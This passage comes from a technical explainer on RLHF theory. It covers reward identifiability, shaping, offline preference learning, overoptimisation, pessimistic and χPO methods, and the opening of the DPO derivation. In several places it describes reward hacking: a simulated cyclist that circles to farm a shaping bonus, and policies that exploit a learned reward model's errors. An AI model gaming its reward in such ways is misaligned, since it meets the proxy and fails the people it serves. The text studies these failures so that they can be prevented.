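Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. If $r(x,y)$ fits the votes, so does $r(x,y) + c(x)$ for any function $c$. Suppose the reward model scores two responses to a second prompt, D and E, at 5 and 6. We can't conclude that D answers its prompt better than C, which scored 2, answers the first prompt, because scores of −5 and −4 would fit the votes on D and E equally well. A developer who keeps only the training examples that score above 3 is therefore relying on constants that the votes did not determine. We can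 safely compare two policies on the same prompts, since the constants cancel in the difference between their average rewards.

The constant also matters if the developer transforms the scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the logistic function, which flattens out at high scores. Applied to raw scores, it would turn 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73, but 5 and 6 into 0.993 and 0.998, which leaves almost no incentive to prefer the better response. The method avoids this by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The logistic function then gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference.

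Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another, and Zhu and colleagues note that their theory extends to such comparisons. But a rater would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good recipe, and it isn't clear what the answer would mean. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from how strongly people prefer one response to another, has the same limitation because its scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them.

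### Scale and noise

With the Boltzmann coefficient $\kappa$ included, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$. Doubling every reward and halving $\kappa$ leaves this probability unchanged. If 73% of raters choose $y_1$ over $y_2$, the reward gap might be 1 with $\kappa = 1$, or 2 with raters who are half as sensitive to it ($\kappa = 1/2$). The votes determine only the product of $\kappa$ and the gap. Zhu and colleagues follow the usual convention and set $\kappa$ to 1.

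This convention affects the meaning of the KL weight $\beta$. The fitted reward is $\kappa r$, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\kappa r/\beta}$. Suppose the developer hires more careful raters, who have the same preferences but a $\kappa$ of 2. The fitted rewards become 0, 2 and 4, and training with $\beta$ still at 1 now returns C with probability 0.80 instead of 0.53. So $\beta$ weighs KL divergence against how reliably raters tell responses apart, rather than against how much people benefit from them. At $\beta = 1$, one unit of KL divergence offsets a fitted reward gap of 1, which is the gap at which 73% of raters pick the better response.

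If $\kappa$ is the same for every prompt, this does little harm, since developers choose $\beta$ by looking at the resulting model. It matters more if raters are more reliable on some prompts than on others, because one $\beta$ cannot correct for that. On a difficult medical question, raters may often pick the worse answer even though the difference matters a great deal. The fitted reward gap is then small and training barely changes the policy, while an obvious but trivial formatting difference changes it a lot. Rawat warns that preference optimisation is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, and an unknown $\kappa$ is one obstacle to such an interpretation. Separating preferences from mistakes is harder still if the mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann model.

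### Potential-based shaping

More changes to the reward function go undetected when a response is treated as a series of steps. The basic result comes from work on reward shaping, which gives a learning system extra rewards along the way to guide it. Shaping can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in a lecture by Klassen (2016), rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

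Klassen gives a simple version in which each step gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back gives a total of $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$, so an agent that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for every move from $s$ to $s'$ add

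$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma = 1$ and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 in total, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero once the task ends, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This shift is the same for every policy from a given start, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

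In text generation, the state is the text so far, and shaping moves credit between tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes shaping rewards with a model that predicts how much of a response remains. The shaped reward at each token reflects whether the policy is getting closer to finishing, without directly rewarding short responses. The predictor should stay fixed during training, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes with the policy.

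Shaping also means that votes on whole responses cannot determine the rewards of individual tokens. Suppose response P reasons first and gives its answer at the end, while response Q answers immediately and then explains. Here are two possible rewards:

| | Opening of P | Rest of P | Opening of Q | Rest of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both reward functions give P a total of 2 and Q a total of 1, so both predict that P wins 73% of votes. They differ by shaping, with a potential of 2 after P's opening and −1 after Q's. The constant for each prompt is part of the same ambiguity, since it corresponds to the prompt's potential.

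### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from various kinds of data, even with unlimited observations. They then asked whether those changes could affect what the developer wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. If all the reward functions that fit the data have the same optimal policies, a developer who only wants an optimal policy can use any of those reward functions.

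| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average | Yes |
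| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to steps that can never occur | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of parts of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of trajectories | Rescaling, changes to impossible steps and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |

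The first row applies when the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so an action the expert never takes must be worse. This rules out the reward of zero everywhere. The Boltzmann rows apply when the analyst knows $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is unknown, rescaling the reward is undetectable in those rows too, though it never changes which policy has the highest reward. In RLHF, raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the potential in the third row can also differ between prompts.

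Comparisons reveal more than demonstrations mainly when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose an action leads to outcome G or outcome H with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each outcome have the same average as rewards of 11 for G and −9 for H, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. Someone who compares trajectories sees which outcome occurred, and would be indifferent between G and H under the first rewards but strongly prefer G under the second. In ordinary text generation, each token has only one possible effect, so comparisons lose this advantage, and the expert writer's demonstrations of A, B and C reveal the same reward gaps as the raters' votes.

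Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity of demonstrations by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of 40 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that an analyst can choose any value $v(s)$ for the future reward expected from each state, and exactly one reward will then fit the policy:

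$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s, a]$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much the expert values varied behaviour. We therefore can't tell from the expert's actions whether an action is good in itself or because of what it leads to. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares fit to select one of these rewards. They describe this as picking a representative, so the fit doesn't identify the true reward.

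These comparison results all assume that people judge a trajectory by its total reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues that rewards are easier to identify if people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

### Why errors carry information

It may seem odd that raters who make mistakes reveal more than raters who don't. If raters never made mistakes, C would always beat B and B would always beat A. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2 would fit those votes as well as 0, 1 and 2. Under the Boltzmann model with $\kappa = 1$, B beats A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 but only 52% of the time if it is 0.1. The analyst can therefore calculate the gap from the probability $p$ that $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

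$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The KL-penalised policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. At $\beta = 1$, rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2 for A, B and C give them probabilities of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.64. The policy returns A more often than B, whereas with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 it returned B more often.

Even without a penalty, gap sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an even chance of A or C is as good as B for certain, but it is much better if B's reward is only 0.1. Both sets of rewards rank the three outcomes the same way, so error-free comparisons between outcomes may not be enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free raters could reveal the relative sizes of the gaps by choosing between such gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited choices between gambles over whole trajectories determine the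 reward function except for shaping (again with the same potential at every starting state), the overall scale and the rewards for steps that can never occur.

Raters' error rates reveal the size of the reward gap between two responses only if they depend on that gap, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results rely heavily on the exact form of that dependence. Suppose response A is better than B, B is better than C, and raters choose the worse response 10% of the time, whatever the pair. An analyst who assumed the Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of 2.2 between A and B and another 2.2 between B and C. The gap between A and C should then be 4.4, but the votes on that pair would also imply 2.2. The analyst could notice from this inconsistency that the model was wrong, but not if there were only two responses, because any split of the votes on a single pair fits some gap.

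Even under the right model, large reward gaps are hard to measure in practice because raters rarely choose the worse response. At a gap of 10 and $\kappa = 1$, they choose it about once in 22,000 votes.

### Features that the comparisons never test

Skalse and colleagues assume that the data include every comparison of the relevant kind. Real datasets contain only some pairs, and more votes on the same pairs cannot make up for the missing ones. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, the votes depend only on $\theta^\top\big(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big)$. As Liu and colleagues point out, the analyst can therefore learn only about combinations of weights that affect these reward differences.

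Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the votes determine the second weight but carry no information about the first. In general, let $\Sigma$ be the average of $dd^\top$ over the pairs in the data, where $d$ is the difference between a pair's features. If $\Sigma v = 0$ for some direction $v$, adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights does not change any vote probability.

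If each response has its own weight, comparisons determine the reward gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. For example, votes on A against B and on B against C also determine the gap between A and C. If raters never compare C with anything, its reward could be any number.

A more realistic problem arises when two features always occur together. Suppose that in every pair, one response is one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. The votes then determine only the sum of the weights on length and detail, so a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on length fits exactly as well as the reverse. But the trained policy can produce responses that are longer without being more detailed. Each unit of padding adds nothing to the reward under the first set of weights and one point under the second.

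This ambiguity is more serious than an unknown constant for each prompt, which adds the same amount to the reward of every response. The best policy now depends on a weight that the votes did not determine, so the result depends on the developer's other choices, such as how they regularise the model. With finite data, features that the comparisons rarely test cause a milder version of the same problem.

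### Transfer to a new environment

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a new length limit cuts responses P and Q off after their openings. Under reward 1, Q earns 1 and P earns 0, because P never reaches its answer. Under reward 2, P earns 2 and Q earns 0. The potentials no longer cancel because the cut-off ends the task in states where the potential isn't zero. A developer could have told the two rewards apart beforehand by asking raters to compare the openings alone. Identifying every step's reward this way would be much harder, because the proof by Skalse and colleagues relies on comparing each step with doing nothing, and few raters could judge a single token like that.

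Changes in the probability of outcomes can have larger effects. Earlier, G and H were equally likely, so rewards of 1 and 1 had the same average as rewards of 11 and −9. If G becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and 9. Another action that earns 2 for certain would then be better under the first reward function but much worse under the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's outcome probabilities change in a new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the original demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The theorem assumes that the reward depends on an action's outcome as well as the action. It doesn't apply to Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories that show the outcomes, but even those comparisons don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen in training.

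A reward that depends only on the state and action can still fail to transfer. The formula from Cao and colleagues contains $\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$, an average over the original environment's transitions. In a new environment that average is wrong, so the added terms are no longer harmless shaping. Cao and colleagues compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a model fitted to people's past behaviour can mispredict how they will respond to a new economic policy.

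Observing people with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, provably determines that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this with a condition for when two experts are enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when two environments are not enough. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward, the data cannot rule out that altered reward. In RLHF, the closest equivalent would be to collect votes under the different conditions in which people will use the model, including on responses cut short by a length limit.

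## What makes RLHF an offline problem, and when are fixed comparisons enough?

With unlimited votes, a developer could determine the reward gaps between the responses that raters compare. In practice, the developer has a finite list of votes, and training may push the policy towards responses that hardly appear in it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the offline problem, but they don't all mean the same thing by "offline".

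### Two questions behind one word

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definitions, in which an offline learner has only a static dataset of past behaviour, while an online learner gathers its own data by acting and seeing what happens. These terms are awkward to apply to language models because gathering data takes two separate steps, in which a model generates responses and people label them.

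PPO on a frozen reward model is online by the first criterion, because the policy generates new responses at every step, but offline by the second, because no rater ever sees those responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by their labels, reserving "online" for those that keep collecting feedback during training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies training by the source of the responses, but uses different terms. It calls training "on-policy" if the current model generated the responses and "off-policy" if something else did, so RLHF is on-policy by that test.

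Current-policy sampling means training on responses that the policy has just generated, whoever or whatever scores them. Fixed labels are human comparisons that the developer collected once, before training. New labels are comparisons that people make of the policy's outputs while it trains. Some methods fit neither kind of labelling exactly. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots on a fixed set of recorded trajectories but choose which pairs to have labelled in each round.

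| Method | Source of the training responses | When people label |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Current policy | Throughout training |
| InstructGPT, PPO stage | Current policy | Before the stage begins |
| DPO | A fixed dataset | Before training |
| Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh pairs | The policy at the start of each round | Between rounds, unless a reward model does the labelling |
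| OPRIDE | A fixed dataset | In rounds, on pairs from the dataset |

What a developer can learn depends more on the labels. In text generation, only the raters' preferences are unknown, and PPO can score a billion responses with a frozen reward model without adding any information about those preferences. Chen and colleagues would class this as a model-based method, one that fits a model of the unknown environment and then plans as if the model were correct. Sampling from the current policy can still help training in other ways, but with fixed labels the statistical problem is offline.

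### How optimisation finds the reward model's mistakes

Take a new prompt with three responses, again called A, B and C but with different rewards from before. A beat B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, which gives a fitted reward gap of $\log(600/400) \approx 0.41$. Suppose that is also the true gap. Only one rater compared C with B, and that rater chose C. But raters in general would choose C over B 30% of the time, so C's true reward is 0.85 below B's and 1.25 below A's.

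Maximum likelihood fits the single vote best by placing C as far above B as the permitted range of rewards allows. C therefore gets the highest fitted reward, and a policy that maximises this reward returns C and loses about 1.25 compared with A. A million comparisons of A with B would measure the gap between them very precisely, but C would still have the highest fitted reward. Nine more comparisons of C with B would help far more, cutting the chance that C gets a higher fitted reward than A from 30% to about 1%, with a further 4% chance of a tie.

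This mistake becomes nearly certain when there are many responses to choose from. If ten responses are as bad as C and each has been compared with B once, the chance that at least one of them won is 97%, and maximising the fitted reward selects one of those winners. A high fitted reward reflects both quality and luck, and luck plays a larger part in the highest one as the number of responses grows.

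Checking the reward model's average accuracy may not reveal the problem. If the largest permitted gap is 2, the fitted gap between C and B is wrong by 2.85, but this pair accounts for only one of the 1,001 comparisons, so the root-mean-square error over the data is about 0.09. The bound by Zhu and colleagues discussed earlier, which shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, limits this data-weighted error. It only weakly constrains the error on a pair that raters rarely saw.

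Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. In our example, the average error would have to be low enough to rule out a large mistake on one pair in a thousand.

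Researchers call the resulting pattern overoptimisation. In a 2022 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained policies on other reward models fitted to its choices. During training, the fitted score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting. A reward model may accurately predict new votes on responses from the same source as its training data and still mislead the policy, because training changes which responses the policy produces.

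### A failure that more data does not fix

Zhu and colleagues proved a formal version of this, using a problem with one prompt and four responses. The reward is a weighted sum of three features, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare response 1 with response 2 $n-1$ times, and response 2 with response 3 once. They never compare response 4, the best response, with any other.

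Response 2 wins its single comparison with response 3 with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. When that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature comes out positive. That lifts response 1 above response 4 and response 2 above response 3, so the greedy policy returns response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. (The published proof argues the case for $n$ above 500, but the same reasoning works for smaller samples.)

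This is an existence result about a lopsided dataset. If the developer had divided the $n$ comparisons evenly between the two pairs, the greedy policy would have been fine for large $n$. But real datasets are lopsided too, because raters mostly see responses the reference policy tends to write.

### Pessimism

The remedy is to score each policy by a lower confidence bound on its reward, which offline reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism. Zhu and colleagues' version has four steps:

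1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, as usual.
2. Find all the weights that remain plausible given the data, meaning every $\theta$ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le f$. Here $\Sigma$ is the same matrix of feature differences as before, $\lambda$ is a small number that makes it invertible, and the radius $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any plausible $\theta$ gives it.
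4. Return the policy with the highest score.

The minimum in step 3 has a formula. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average of the features of the policy's responses, the score is

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|$$

The first term is the ordinary fitted reward. The second is a penalty that is large when the policy's features differ from $v$ in a direction the comparisons rarely tested. The formula includes the reference vector $v$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

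The same idea works on A, B and C. With B as the reference and a one-sided 95% confidence bound for each gap, A scores 0.30, B scores 0 and C scores −2.9, so the pessimistic choice is A. C would have to win its first six comparisons with B to overtake A, and the probability of that is less than one in a thousand.

When response 3 is the reference in the four-response problem, the feature difference between responses 4 and 3 is (0, 1, 0). This is the same as the difference between responses 1 and 2, which raters compared $n-1$ times. The penalty on response 4 therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, even though no rater saw that response. The penalty on response 1 doesn't shrink, because it depends on the single comparison of responses 2 and 3.

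The proof that this works in general is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward, measured relative to the same reference. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the algorithm returns and $\pi^*$ any policy we want to compare it with. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The last is never positive if the true weights are among the plausible ones, because then the score cannot exceed the true reward. The loss is then at most the first bracket, which is at most twice the penalty on $\pi^*$. This bound depends only on how much information the data give about $\pi^*$, so mistakes about other policies do not affect it.

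In the four-response problem this gives a loss that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor on every problem with similar data.

They simulated the four-response problem with $n$ between 10 and 500, repeating each sample size 100 times. The data-weighted error of the fitted weights shrank with $n$ as the theory predicts. The greedy and pessimistic policies both use these weights, but only the pessimistic policy's loss shrank. This confirms the theorem on the problem built to prove it, but does not measure how common such datasets are.

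The theoretical radius is also very wide. If we set its unspecified constant to 1 and ignore the confidence level, the penalty on response 4 exceeds its 0.1 advantage over response 3 until $n$ reaches about 100,000. Until then, the algorithm would return response 3. The mistake is small here, but it suggests that anyone who uses pessimism in practice will have to tune the penalty.

Pessimism is a disadvantage when the rare response is good. If C truly beat B 90% of the time, the pessimistic policy would still return A after one comparison and lose 1.8.

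### Coverage

The guarantee depends on how well the data represent the responses that a good policy would give. Theorists measure this with a coverage coefficient. If raters compared responses drawn from the reference policy, the version that Huang and colleagues use is

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference policy and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the first section's example, the reference probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The optimal policy for $\beta = 1$ has a coefficient of about 1.75, and always returning C has a coefficient of $1/0.2 = 5$. If the reference policy gave C once in a thousand responses, always returning it would have a coefficient of 1,000.

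The coefficient limits how far the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $e(x,y)$ be the error in a response's fitted reward, with the constant for each prompt removed, and let $\varepsilon$ be its root-mean-square size over the reference policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}}\;\varepsilon$$

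With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a coefficient of 100, the average error on the new policy's responses could be as large as 1. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, the number of comparisons needed to keep the error at a given size is proportional to $\mathcal{C}^\pi$.

A greedy method is safe only if the data cover every policy it might return, a condition called all-policy concentrability. Otherwise, it may return a bad policy because it overestimated that policy's value. A pessimistic method needs only single-policy concentrability, or coverage of one good policy. Fixed comparisons are then enough to do nearly as well as that policy. If the data cover no good policy, these guarantees are weak, and the developer needs new labels.

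A language model typically gives every possible response some probability, so in a weak sense the reference policy covers everything. Latham and Moharrami warn in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) that this does not ensure good statistical coverage, which can be poor for long responses. Suppose a response involves 100 choices between two tokens, the reference policy makes each choice evenly, and training shifts the odds to 65–35. Each choice has a coverage coefficient of 1.09, and the coefficients multiply, so the whole response has a coefficient of about 5,500. The KL divergence is only 4.6 because it adds across choices.

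A reward model can learn about responses it has never seen, as with response 4. This coefficient doesn't account for that because it treats each response as a separate item, and if that were accurate, learning from fixed labels would be hopeless for long texts. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure coverage by features. However, we rarely know whether a real reward model's features carry over to what the trained policy will write.

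### Does the KL penalty supply pessimism?

Standard RLHF already uses a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this penalty keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, and they offer their analysis as a rationale for it. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is the right idea but too weak.

The KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, so the penalty is at most $\beta \log \mathcal{C}^\pi$. The reward error it has to offset can be as large as $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}\,\varepsilon$, which grows much faster with the coefficient. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and a coefficient of 100, the error could be 1 while the penalty is at most 0.23.

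Huang and colleagues propose charging for the coverage coefficient itself:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$$

Up to constants, $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence between the two policies. The possible overestimate minus the penalty is now $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^\pi}\,\varepsilon - \beta\,\mathcal{C}^\pi$. Completing the square bounds this by $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ however far the policy moves, whereas the KL penalty gives no such bound.

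The two penalties also lead to very different policies. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, while the $\chi^2$ penalty limits the factor to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues add the two penalties together, because the $\chi^2$ penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra that DPO relies on. Their algorithm, χPO, is DPO with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ replaced by the ratio plus its logarithm.

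They illustrate the difference with a safe response that has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of what the reference policy produces. Two rare responses each have probability $1/2n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and everything else also has a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that no rater sees either rare response, in which case the data cannot show which is the good one. Suppose the fitted reward model has them the wrong way round. For $n = 1{,}000$, the formulas for the two optimal policies give these losses compared with always returning the safe response:

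| β | Loss with the KL penalty | Loss with both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.006 |

At $\beta = 0.072$, the KL-penalised policy returns the bad response half the time, although the reference policy returns it once in 2,000. A developer who happened to choose $\beta = 0.145$ would lose little, so this example shows only that the KL penalty can fail when $\beta$ is chosen badly. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example where it fails for every value of $\beta$.

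They also prove that χPO has the single-policy guarantee. With a well-chosen $\beta$, its loss compared with any policy $\pi^*$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The constant in front includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. Zhu and colleagues' error bound has a similar factor, the $1/\gamma$ discussed earlier. The best $\beta$ also depends on the coverage of $\pi^*$, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

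They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise online posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the win rates.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too small. Part of this advantage is expected, because at the same $\beta$ χPO applies a second penalty in addition to the KL penalty. The results are good evidence that χPO is more robust to these choices, but they don't show that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO.

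Other forms of pessimism rely on disagreement between models. Yang and colleagues' OPRIDE trains several value estimates and gives less weight to future reward where those estimates disagree most. They present this as a defence against overoptimisation. They report strong results on some simulated robot tasks with only ten labelled pairs, though these results are partly due to their method of choosing informative pairs.

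### Rewards that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues' main theorems assume that the features are known and fixed. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards has an extra term that doesn't vanish however many comparisons there are. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave guarantees for much more general classes of reward function. Their algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, keeps a confidence set of rewards around it, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst reward in the set. It needs only polynomially many comparisons to match any target policy that the data cover.

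The reward in their theory can depend on the whole trajectory in any way, so the data must cover whole trajectories. Their lower bounds indicate that this coverage is necessary, which makes the problem harder than ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step.

Such guarantees are hard to turn into working algorithms because searching over every plausible reward takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that penalises each trajectory by the largest difference between any two plausible rewards for it. Computing this penalty is intractable for general function classes.

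In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. With this added structure, their pessimistic algorithm needs the data to cover only the individual situations and actions that a good policy would encounter. For tasks with $H$ steps, its loss is of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the good policy visits a situation and action to how often they appear together in the data.

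This helps with a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes, but not much with text, because the situation at each token includes everything written so far. At the last token, the ratio for a single step is therefore the ratio for the whole response.

Ren and Xie also show that it matters whether rewards add up across steps. If an $H$-step task succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the data record only whether the whole task succeeded, a learner may need about $2^H$ trajectories even with good coverage, which is about a million for 20 steps.

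Real reward models only loosely meet the assumptions of these theories. Latham and Moharrami note that the standard confidence bound doesn't automatically apply to a neural reward model whose features change during training. They add that if the true reward is not in the assumed class, the resulting error may persist however many comparisons the developer collects.

Single-policy coverage can also stop being enough if people's choices don't follow a reward. Raters as a group might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no response is best. A natural goal is then a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues constructed two problems of this general kind in which the data cover such a policy well, with each of its responses at least half as likely in the data as under the policy. Yet for any learning method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two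 problems some rival beats the learned policy about 53% of the time on average. To know that a policy has no such rival, a developer needs data on the rivals too.

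## How does direct preference optimisation remove the separate reward model?

Given a fixed set of labelled comparisons, standard RLHF first trains a reward model on them, then uses the reward model to train a policy. The second step takes most of the computation, because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model, sampling during training or a reinforcement learning algorithm.

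### The derivation

Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives, as before,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels, which leaves

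$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

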